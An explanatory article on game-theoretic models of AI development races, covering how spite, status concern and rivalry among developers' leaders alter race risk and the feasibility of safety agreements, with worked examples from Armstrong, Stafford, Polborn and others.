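# Spite, status and personal rivalry in models of competitive AI development

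## What do spite, status-seeking and rivalry mean in a model of competing developers?

Models of competitive AI development use game theory to analyse how organisations behave when each wants to be first to build a very capable AI system. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A *developer* is an organisation building the most capable systems. Developers are in a *race* if they can raise their chance of finishing first by taking fewer safety precautions. A *safety agreement* is any arrangement by which competing developers jointly take more precautions, or go more slowly, than each would alone.

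Most race models assume that developers care only about their own results. But the people who run them sometimes care a good deal about who else does well. Two developers that both want safety might still fail to agree because neither leader can bear to see the other win. Several motives could explain this, and each would be satisfied by different terms of an agreement, so it helps to separate them before modelling them.

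### Payoffs and two simple games

A party's *payoff* is a number for how good that party considers an outcome. It can depend on money, safety, fame or a rival's misfortune. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices, one for each party, in which no party can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

The table shows one developer's payoffs in two games, with numbers from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). The other developer faces the same payoffs. "Careful" and "hasty" replace the original labels.

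| This developer / its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| careful / careful | 3 | 4 |
| careful / hasty | 1 | 0 |
| hasty / careful | 4 | 3 |
| hasty / hasty | 2 | 3 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a developer's payoff is one unit higher if it is hasty, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 against a careful rival, 2 rather than 1 against a hasty one). Both developers are therefore hasty and get 2, when both could have had 3 by being careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out that each player only has to know their own payoffs for this argument to work.

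The *stag hunt* is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Here a developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful (4 against 3) and hasty if its rival is hasty (3 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, and the obstacle to reaching the better one is a lack of trust. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either expects 2 from care and 3 from haste, so it will probably play safe by being hasty.

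Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes a 60% chance of another round after each round, and lets players choose between always being hasty and being careful until the other player is hasty. Against an opponent with the careful policy, a player earns an average total of 7.5 by using the same policy and 7 by always being hasty. Against an opponent who is always hasty, the careful policy earns 4 and constant haste earns 5.

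When two developers both want safety, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers joint caution to any other outcome. If they are purely self-interested, mistrust can still prevent them from cooperating. With spite, a leader may no longer prefer joint caution, because it counts the rival's benefit as a drawback.

### Several motives for one refusal

*Spite* is willingness to give up something of one's own so that another gets less. Biologists, following W. D. Hamilton, use the word more strictly to mean harming oneself in order to harm another more, a definition that *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) uses a weaker sense, in which an agent puts its own payoff first and hurts others only when choosing between options that are equally good for itself. Such an agent never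 reduces its own payoff to do harm, but it might well withhold a favour that it could do at no loss to itself.

*Status concern* is caring about one's rank or recognition, whether or not money depends on it. *Rivalry* is a competitive relationship with a particular opponent, built by shared history, that raises the stakes of beating them. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, argue that its intensity depends on how close the competitors are, what they are like and how they have competed before. Kilduff, Galinsky and Gallo's *Whatever It Takes to Win* attributes rivalry to repeated, evenly matched competition. *Negative reciprocity* is harming someone in return for a perceived wrong, even with nothing to gain from it later. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes this from the ordinary tit-for-tat of repeated dealings, in which people retaliate because they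 expect future benefits.

Suppose developer B proposes that it and developer A test each other's models for dangerous abilities before release, and A's chief executive refuses. Plain self-interest could explain the refusal if the tests would delay A's product by a month or expose its methods. If A would gain on balance and the chief executive refuses because B would benefit too, that is spite. A chief executive concerned with status might accept B benefiting and object only to the public seeing B as the company that brought safety testing to the industry. If the motive is personal rivalry with B, the chief executive would sign the same agreement with a third company. If B had earlier hired away A's testing team, the refusal may be retaliation, or negative reciprocity.

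An outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell these motives apart, but varying the offer would reveal more. Paying A for the delay should persuade a self-interested refuser, and sharing the credit should persuade one who cares about status. An apology might work on a reciprocator. None of this helps much with a spiteful refuser unless the offer to A is large compared with what B gets.

### The spite weight

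The simplest way to put spite into a model is to subtract part of the rival's payoff from one's own:

value = own payoff − σ × rival's payoff

The *spite weight*, σ (sigma), is the amount A's chief executive subtracts from A's payoff for each unit B receives. Suppose joint testing would leave A with 6 and B with 8. At σ = 0, which is plain self-interest, the chief executive values this outcome at 6. At σ = 0.5 the value is 6 − 4 = 2, and at σ = 1, where only the difference between the payoffs counts, it is 6 − 8 = −2.

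The weight σ is also the most someone will give up to make the rival lose one unit. With σ = 0.5, that is half a unit. As long as σ is below 1, nobody gives up more than the rival loses, so every act of spite that leaves the actor worse off also meets Hamilton's stricter definition.

*The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) uses this formula, with α in place of σ, to explain overbidding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a self-interested bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. A bidder with a spite weight of 1 does best to bid halfway between their own valuation and 1 if they face one opponent who bids honestly and whose valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the item is worth 0.6 to them, they bid 0.8. Sometimes they win and overpay,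 but on average the satisfaction of making the opponent pay more outweighs that loss.

In Morgan and colleagues' model, the bids are the same whether the motive is envy or "shrewd calculation". As an example of such calculation, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham point out in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* that in a closed market, a competitor's loss today may well become one's own gain tomorrow. Managers with no feelings about a rival might behave as if σ were 0.3 because customers who leave the rival come to them. A positive σ in a company's conduct is therefore weak evidence of personal hostility.

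Authors scale the weight differently. Brandt and colleagues split a total weight of 1 between a bidder's own profit and its competitors' losses, so a weight of one third on losses corresponds to σ = 0.5. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model uses a related quantity, enmity, which measures how much less a team values a rival's success than its own. Two parties can also have different values of σ, as the bidders do in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, and this seems the more natural assumption for two chief executives.

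The formula has a serious weakness where catastrophe is possible. At σ = 1, it assigns a value of zero to any outcome in which both parties do equally well, whether both prosper or both are ruined, though hardly anyone is indifferent between the two. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses a similar linear formula for people dividing $10, and warns that it would "obviously be unsuitable" where the stakes were large. A high σ is safer to read as describing how leaders feel about money, market share and credit than how they feel about disaster.

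### Other ways to write the motive down

A fixed σ also fits the small-stakes evidence imperfectly. Levine looked at the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and both get nothing after a rejection. Responders rejected about a third of demands around $7. A fixed weight can explain this only if the middle group of players count each dollar the other gets as a loss of 3/7 of a dollar, so that getting $3 while the other gets $7 is worth nothing to them. But players with that weight would demand $7 when proposing, because that would be worth $3.71 to them on average, against $3.43 for demanding $6. The most common demand was about $6.

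Levine's solution was to let the weight depend on what a player believes about the opponent:

value = own payoff + [(a + λb) / (1 + λ)] × opponent's payoff

Here *a* is the player's own attitude, from −1 (very spiteful) to 1 (very altruistic), *b* is the attitude the player attributes to the opponent, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much *b* matters. One set of values that fits the data has λ = 0.45, with *a* at −0.9 for spiteful players, −0.22 for the middle group and 0.29 for altruists. A player in the middle group then acts with a σ of about 0.06 if they believe the opponent is an altruist, and about 0.43 if they believe the opponent is spiteful. If anything like this holds for heads of companies, gossip about a rival's character could damage a negotiation even though nobody's own attitude had changed.

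Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a dislike of unequal results:

value = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

They assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will pay $1 to cut the opponent's payoff by $1.25, as would someone with σ = 0.8. If the same player is ahead and has β = 0.5, they are indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the opponent. So a chief executive with these preferences could be spiteful while behind and fairly generous once ahead.

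The formula leaves out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but exclude them because they had almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments under study. That may not hold in a race between two companies. Their later survey, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, also describes a one-sided version by Gary Bolton, in which a player suffers from being behind but does not care about the other player once ahead.

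Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, make room for people who like to lead:

value = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

With *competitive preferences*, which Charness and Rabin link to the psychology of status, *w* is zero or negative whether the player is ahead or behind, and at least as negative when behind. At *w* = −0.5, a player would give up a third of a unit to reduce the other's payoff by one unit. Charness and Rabin write σ for the value of *w* when behind, so their σ is not the spite weight and has the opposite sign convention. They also include a term, θ, that lowers *w* when the other party has misbehaved, which is the simplest form of negative reciprocity. In their experiments, θ seems to matter more than competitiveness. Players who were behind but had not been mistreated put a weight close to zero on the other's payoff,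 and mistreatment lowered players' weights, sometimes below zero.

A leader might also care about *rank alone*, with a payoff of, say, 1 for finishing first and 0 for finishing second. The size of the gap then makes no difference. Such a leader would give up nothing to shrink a rival's profits if the order stayed the same, and almost anything to change the order. Two such leaders can never both gain from a deal on a single ranking, though they might if each cared about a different one, for instance if one wanted the most capable system and the other the safest. Political scientists have a similar idea about states. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) discusses contests in which "winning is more important than doing well", and finds that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two actors.

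Rivalry is directed at a particular opponent, and none of these formulas singles one out. Levine treats all opponents alike because the players in the experiments were anonymous, but grants that in general people's regard for others may depend on who those others are. The heads of competing companies know each other's identities, so to represent rivalry between them, a modeller needs a separate σ for each pair and some account of how it grows with their history.

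### Whose preferences are they?

The discussion so far treats each developer as a single decision-maker. In practice, a chief executive may hate a rival while the board wants to avoid conflict and the engineers have friends at the other company. The simplest way to model this is to average their values of σ, weighted by their influence over the firm's decisions. If a chief executive with σ = 0.8 and a board with σ = 0 each have half the influence, the firm acts with σ = 0.4.

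Averaging can be too optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gregory Kavka's idea that the conflicting sides of one person may bargain like separate players. Suppose one side cares about health and wants a granola bar, while the other cares about taste and wants ice cream. Both would settle for sherbet, but if both insist on their first choice, the person buys nothing, which each side likes less than sherbet. The encyclopedia suggests that corporations and governments may work this way too, since their internal fights are often public. A chief executive who insists on no deal with the rival and a board that insists on a full deal could likewise miss a limited one that both would have accepted.

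The choice of actor also determines which payoffs belong in the formula. A safety agreement might barely reduce the firm's revenue but greatly reduce its founder's prestige, so a model of the firm would predict that it signs, while a model of the founder would predict a refusal. The choice of actor affects the remedy as well. If the hostility belongs to one person, a board can bypass or replace that person. But Kilduff and colleagues apply their account of rivalry to groups and firms as well as individuals, and if a whole workforce has spent years measuring itself against one competitor, a new chief executive may not lower σ by much.

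## How does enmity between developers change the danger of a race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that more enmity between teams never makes a race safer. Enmity also affects whether it helps for teams to know each other's progress. But their measure of enmity combines what a team loses by coming second with how much it resents the winner. Most later models either do the same or leave resentment out.

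### The model

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

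Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.3. A scores 0.1 (0.7 − 0.6) and B scores 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3), so B wins despite being less capable, and there is a 70% chance of disaster. A's greater caution does not lower that chance, because it depends only on the winner's safety level.

The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. With μ = 10, it can make up only a tenth of that gap.

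In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and is the same for all teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### Teams that know nothing

In the simplest case, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in roughly this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

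Suppose every team chooses the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team now lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, there is a benefit and a cost:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of a rival gains it *se*. The expected benefit is ε × se/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε × 1/n.

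In equilibrium these are equal, which gives

s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives a value of s above 1, teams choose complete safety (s = 1). The risk of disaster is 1 − s. For two teams with μ = 1, the risk is 0.50 at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5, so moderate enmity adds no risk in this case. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so two teams with e = 1 are as dangerous as four with e = 0.5.

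### What information changes

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability *c* chooses

s = c / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams are the least careful, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Averaging over the possible winners gives a disaster risk of 1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], as long as μ is below en − e + 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses safety s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake.

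These are the risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Both races are more dangerous when the teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will two teams that know they are closely matched.

At an enmity of e = 0.5, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. With public information, a second team that is clearly behind and doesn't much mind losing gives up, so the leader can be careful. With private information, no team knows that it has lost. When enmity is almost zero, the formulas give almost no risk with public information but a one-in-three risk with private information. A team with a capability of 0.1 would be quite happy for a stronger,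 more careful team to win, but it wants to stay ahead of any weaker, more reckless team. So it chooses a safety level of about 0.1, and every other team reasons in the same way.

When skill matters more, private information becomes safer than public information. At e = 0.5, this happens once μ is above about 1.67. A disaster with private information requires a weak winner, so every team has to be weak. A disaster with public information only requires the top two teams to be close in skill, and as μ grows, this second condition remains likely for longer than the first.

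The amount of luck involved also matters. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. They found that public information is then safer than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. An earlier draft, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44. Even with this much enmity, public information is safer unless a team whose score is 0.2 higher has at least a 77% chance of winning.

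These results all assume teams that choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop at any time. When the risk of disaster is high enough compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If the firms cannot monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance. One of its findings, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The case for openness therefore looks better when firms can react to each other over time than when they choose once, at least for firms that would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same.

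### Enmity mixes loss with malice

A team can have high enmity (*e*) without any feelings about its rivals, although the word suggests hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as "the opportunity cost of losing the race". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also gives material reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Coming first may not be much of an advantage, or the disaster may threaten an economy the firm depends on.

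Armstrong and colleagues do not separate material loss from malice, but the spite weight σ makes it fairly easy to do so. Suppose the loser keeps a share *m* of whatever the winner gets, and a disaster leaves both with 0. A developer that subtracts σ times its rival's payoff then values its own success at 1 − σm and the rival's success at m − σ. Rescaling so that its own success is worth 1, as in the original model, gives

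e = (1 − m)(1 + σ) / (1 − σm)

| Share the loser keeps | σ = 0 (selfish) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (cares only about the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| m = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 2 |

A selfish developer in a winner-take-all race already has *e* = 1, the highest value in the original paper, without any malice. A developer that cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's has *e* = 2 however much the loser keeps, so sharing the prize does not reduce its enmity. The same *e* can also have different causes. For example, *e* could be 0.5 for a selfish developer that would keep half the prize if it lost, or for one with σ = 0.4 that would keep three quarters.

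The formula also shows that a developer would prefer a disaster to its rival's success when e is above 1, which happens whenever σ is greater than *m*.

Enmity depends heavily on what counts as part of the prize. If a disaster would kill everyone, the loser of a safe race keeps their life, which for most people is nearly all of the prize. Suppose survival is worth 9 to the head of a company and winning adds 1. Then m = 0.9, and a selfish leader has an enmity of 0.1. If the leader has σ = 1 and resents the rival's survival as well as the rival's winnings, enmity is 2. If the leader resents only the winnings, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so enmity is 0.2.

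A leader's spite is more likely to concern money and credit than survival. It therefore probably adds little to enmity when the disaster is human extinction, and a good deal more when it is something like a scandal that ruins both firms. This is a reason to be careful with models that represent enmity with a single number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, avoids part of the problem by using separate parameters for the winner's advantage and the cost of catastrophe. It argues that with a single parameter, losing control of a superintelligent AI would count as no worse than living under the other country's technological supremacy.

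### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues mention that *e* could be above 1 but leave this out of their paper. Nothing in the derivation for teams without information depends on the limit, though, so the formula can go further. For two teams with μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 0.67 at e = 1.5 and 0.75 at e = 2. (These figures, and the others in this subsection, are new calculations and do not come from the paper.)

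With public information, the risk stays at 0.67 however far *e* rises above 1, because at *e* = 1 the second team is already willing to drop every precaution to overtake. So at *e* = 2, a race with public information is slightly safer than one with no information, whereas the original paper finds that having no information is safest throughout the range it covers.

Suppose only one of the two developers in a winner-take-all race is spiteful, with μ = 1 and no information. The selfish developer has e = 1, and the spiteful one has σ = 0.5 and therefore e = 1.5. In equilibrium the spiteful developer chooses a safety level of about 0.39 and wins about 57% of the time, while the selfish one chooses about 0.46. The risk is 0.58, roughly halfway between the risk if neither were spiteful (0.50) and if both were (0.67). Part of the increase comes from the selfish developer responding to its rival's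 lower safety level, since it would have chosen 0.50 against another selfish developer.

With public information, the danger depends on which team is ahead, because only the second team's enmity affects the leader's choice of safety level. The more strongly the second team is tempted to overtake, the less safety the leader chooses. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if the second team has e = 0.5, and 0.2 if it has e = 1. The leader's own enmity has no effect because the leader will win in any case.

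In all these examples, a team can thwart its rival only by winning. In their draft, Emery, Park and Trager also consider disasters that depend partly on the loser's precautions, as they might if both teams' systems were in use. A team with e = 1 then has no reason to make a rival's success safer. If the two teams' precautions count equally and luck plays no part, the draft's formula gives a risk of 0.75 at e = 1, compared with 0.50 when only the winner's precautions count. Extending the formula to e = 1.5 gives about 0.92. A developer this hostile would prefer its rival's system to be less safe, and might withhold a safety technique that it could share at no loss to itself.

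### A leader and a hostile laggard

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race between two states, though much of the reasoning applies to companies too. Each state gradually moves through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (once it knows enough) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of finishing first, but at a higher risk of disaster. At the highest level of knowledge there is no risk.

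Stafford and colleagues set the payoffs at 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity and stays below 1. These are Armstrong's payoffs with 1 subtracted. Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

Enmity also determines whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. If enmity is low, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance, it gambles on technology that it barely understands. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete just as well with something safer. For one range of conditions, Stafford and colleagues work out when both sides wait until the technology is completely safe. If deploying the weaker version ends the race 10% of the time and,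 when the state understands it well, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, both sides wait as long as enmity (*e*) is at most 0.2.

More surprisingly, safety improvements can make a disaster more likely in the model. In an example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, but are much more cautious if it is above about 20%. Reducing this chance from 21% to 16% therefore increases the overall risk of disaster. With higher enmity, states are willing to deploy more dangerous versions anyway, so safety improvements are less likely to backfire. This suggests that giving safety research to developers that hate each other may be particularly useful, even if they are the least likely to share it themselves.

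Both sides have the same *e* in this model, so it does not directly cover a race with one spiteful developer. Its logic suggests that a spiteful laggard would be more dangerous than a spiteful leader, as in Armstrong's model with public information. Even a leader with no hostility of its own might respond by deploying sooner, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call enmity "equally a measure of the degree of desperation", so a laggard that isn't spiteful might take the same risks if losing would bankrupt it.

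### When the most reckless developer decides

In Armstrong's model, the first AI determines the outcome. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every developer's technology is in use and that the least restricted one determines whether there is a catastrophe. Nobody knows in advance how few restrictions would cause one. If there is no catastrophe, developers with fewer restrictions have stronger technology and are more likely to win. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1.

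In Armstrong's terms, e = π/(1 + π). A developer with π = 0.1, for whom a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, has an enmity of about 0.09, so it is much less desperate to win than the developers in most of the examples above.

A developer with tighter restrictions than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without making a catastrophe any less likely, because the rival's looser system determines the risk. It will therefore loosen its restrictions until they match its rival's. In equilibrium all developers have the same restrictions, and which level can last depends entirely on the developer most tempted to loosen them further, the one with the highest π.

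Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Two developers compete, and a developer whose technology is 10% stronger than its rival's wins about 57% of the time. If both have π = 0.1, the lowest risk they can sustain is 6.7%. If one or both have π = 0.2, it is 12%. Spite could account for this difference, since a developer with π = 0.1 that also minds its rival winning the prize, with a σ of about 0.83, behaves as if its π were 0.2.

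In Polborn's model, one spiteful developer creates as much risk as two, whereas in Armstrong's, adding one raises the risk only about halfway to what two would cause. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a company that comes second could still cause a catastrophe with its own system. If it could, it doesn't reduce the risk much that most heads of AI companies are reasonable people.

Even 12% is optimistic, since it holds only if the developers settle on the safest level they can sustain. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because no developer gains from being the only careful one. Polborn follows earlier work in treating the safest equilibrium as the natural one to coordinate on, but that assumption seems less reliable when the developers don't talk to each other.

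Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, as long as nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. With three developers, all with π = 0.1, the risk in the example falls from 6.7% to 6.1%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat two rivals than one. But each new developer could also be the most reckless. If the third has π = 0.2, the risk rises to 11%.

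### Models in which nobody is spiteful

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion, that more competitors increase the risk. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed.

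Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain why a chief executive would warn that AI might be catastrophic and build it anyway, although an outsider could easily see this as malice, such as a wish to keep it from a hated rival.

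According to the same article, if one firm can convincingly commit to being careful, its competitors should slow down too. By the same logic, a firm with a reputation for spite, even an undeserved one, would probably make its competitors speed up, because they would expect it to rush.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best choice. In a population of 100 virtual developers, some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Each developer compares its average payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the further it is behind. With the paper's settings, a developer whose average payoff is 10 units lower switches with a probability of about 73%.

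There is no term for spite here. Unsafe developers are faster, but they may suffer a setback that costs them everything they have gained. When the final prize is close and large, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and everyone is better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
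- Above 78%, safe development spreads.

Han and colleagues do not discuss the case of one spiteful developer, but we can work it out from their payoffs. Suppose the chance of a setback is 75%, and ignore everything except the final prize. If two safe developers get 0.5 each, an unsafe one facing a safe one gets 0.375 on average and the safe one gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get about 0.19 each. This is a stag hunt, and a selfish developer that trusts its rival to be safe will be safe too, since 0.5 is more than 0.375. But a developer with a spite weight of σ values joint safety at 0.5 − 0.5σ, so it prefers to be unsafe if σ is above 0.25. Its rival then gets nothing by being safe and about 0.19 by being unsafe, so it gives up on safety too, even if it feels no spite.

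Copying successful players can also produce something like spite on its own. If there are only two developers and one copies the other whenever it is behind, only who has more matters, which is the same comparison a developer with σ = 1 makes. In a population of 100 the effect is small, because hurting one opponent barely changes a player's standing among the rest.

There is some evidence that people in a race respond more to their opponent than to the danger. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The planned comparison between these groups did not support the idea that higher risk made people more careful, and participants' general attitudes to risk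 did not explain their choices either. Their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. That fear is not necessarily spite, because a player who wanted only the prize would also fear losing it.

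## When does spite make a safety agreement impossible?

Two developers in a stag hunt can agree to be careful if they trust each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma trust is not enough. Spite can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It also weakens the threat of retaliation and narrows the range of compromises both developers would accept. But it rules out every agreement only when a developer cares about nothing except the difference between its own result and its rival's. The figures involving σ below are new calculations, not taken from the works cited.

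### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, takes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, works out when that would be true. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to get AGI first. But if either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, which represents dangers such as war or losing control of the AI. The arithmetic would be the same for two companies.

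Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a hasty one. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, an expected gain of 1.2 because first place is worth 6 more than second. If the shared cost is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 2, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

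A philosophy teacher who writes online as Ikaxas reached a similar result in a 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. If someone does, there is some probability that they lose control of it and everyone is doomed. Otherwise the winner gains as much as the loser loses. Building against a rival that has paused is then worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below

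(value of winning) / (value of winning + badness of doom)

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold probability of doom is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. Ikaxas was replying to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that mutual restraint could not work unless the probability of doom was far above 50%. By the essay's formula, that holds only for people who think doom is no worse than winning is good.

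Despite their titles, the two works largely agree on the structure of the race. Both models contain both games, and which one applies depends on how dangerous the players think it is to rush. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks, while Ikaxas thinks most of the people in charge already take doom seriously enough.

There are other possibilities too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas give these results:

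- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

In the model, hostility is part of the winner's advantage. If that advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

At the other extreme, developers may have no common interest in caution. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players earn 2 each per round if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Over the whole race, they can expect 59 each if both are always safe, and 68 each if both are always unsafe, before allowing for the risk of losing everything. Joint safety is therefore better only if that risk is above about 13%, so the group whose risk could reach only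 10% had nothing to gain from agreeing to be safe.

Several critics of racing doubt that it serves even a selfish player. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for whoever does it. These arguments appeal to self-interest, so they may not persuade a leader who would accept a worse result to see a rival do even worse.

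### What spite does to a stag hunt

Take a stag hunt in which joint caution gives each developer 4 and joint haste gives each 2. If only one is hasty, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. Subtracting σ times the rival's payoff gives the following values:

| This developer / its rival | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful / careful | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| hasty / careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| hasty / hasty | 2 | 1 | 0 |
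| careful / hasty | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

Joint caution is worth 4 − 4σ. Betraying a careful rival is worth 3, with nothing subtracted because the rival gets 0. Joint caution is therefore an equilibrium only if 4 − 4σ ≥ 3, which means σ ≤ 1/4. When σ is between 1/4 and 1, haste is better whatever the rival does, yet both developers still prefer joint caution to joint haste, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

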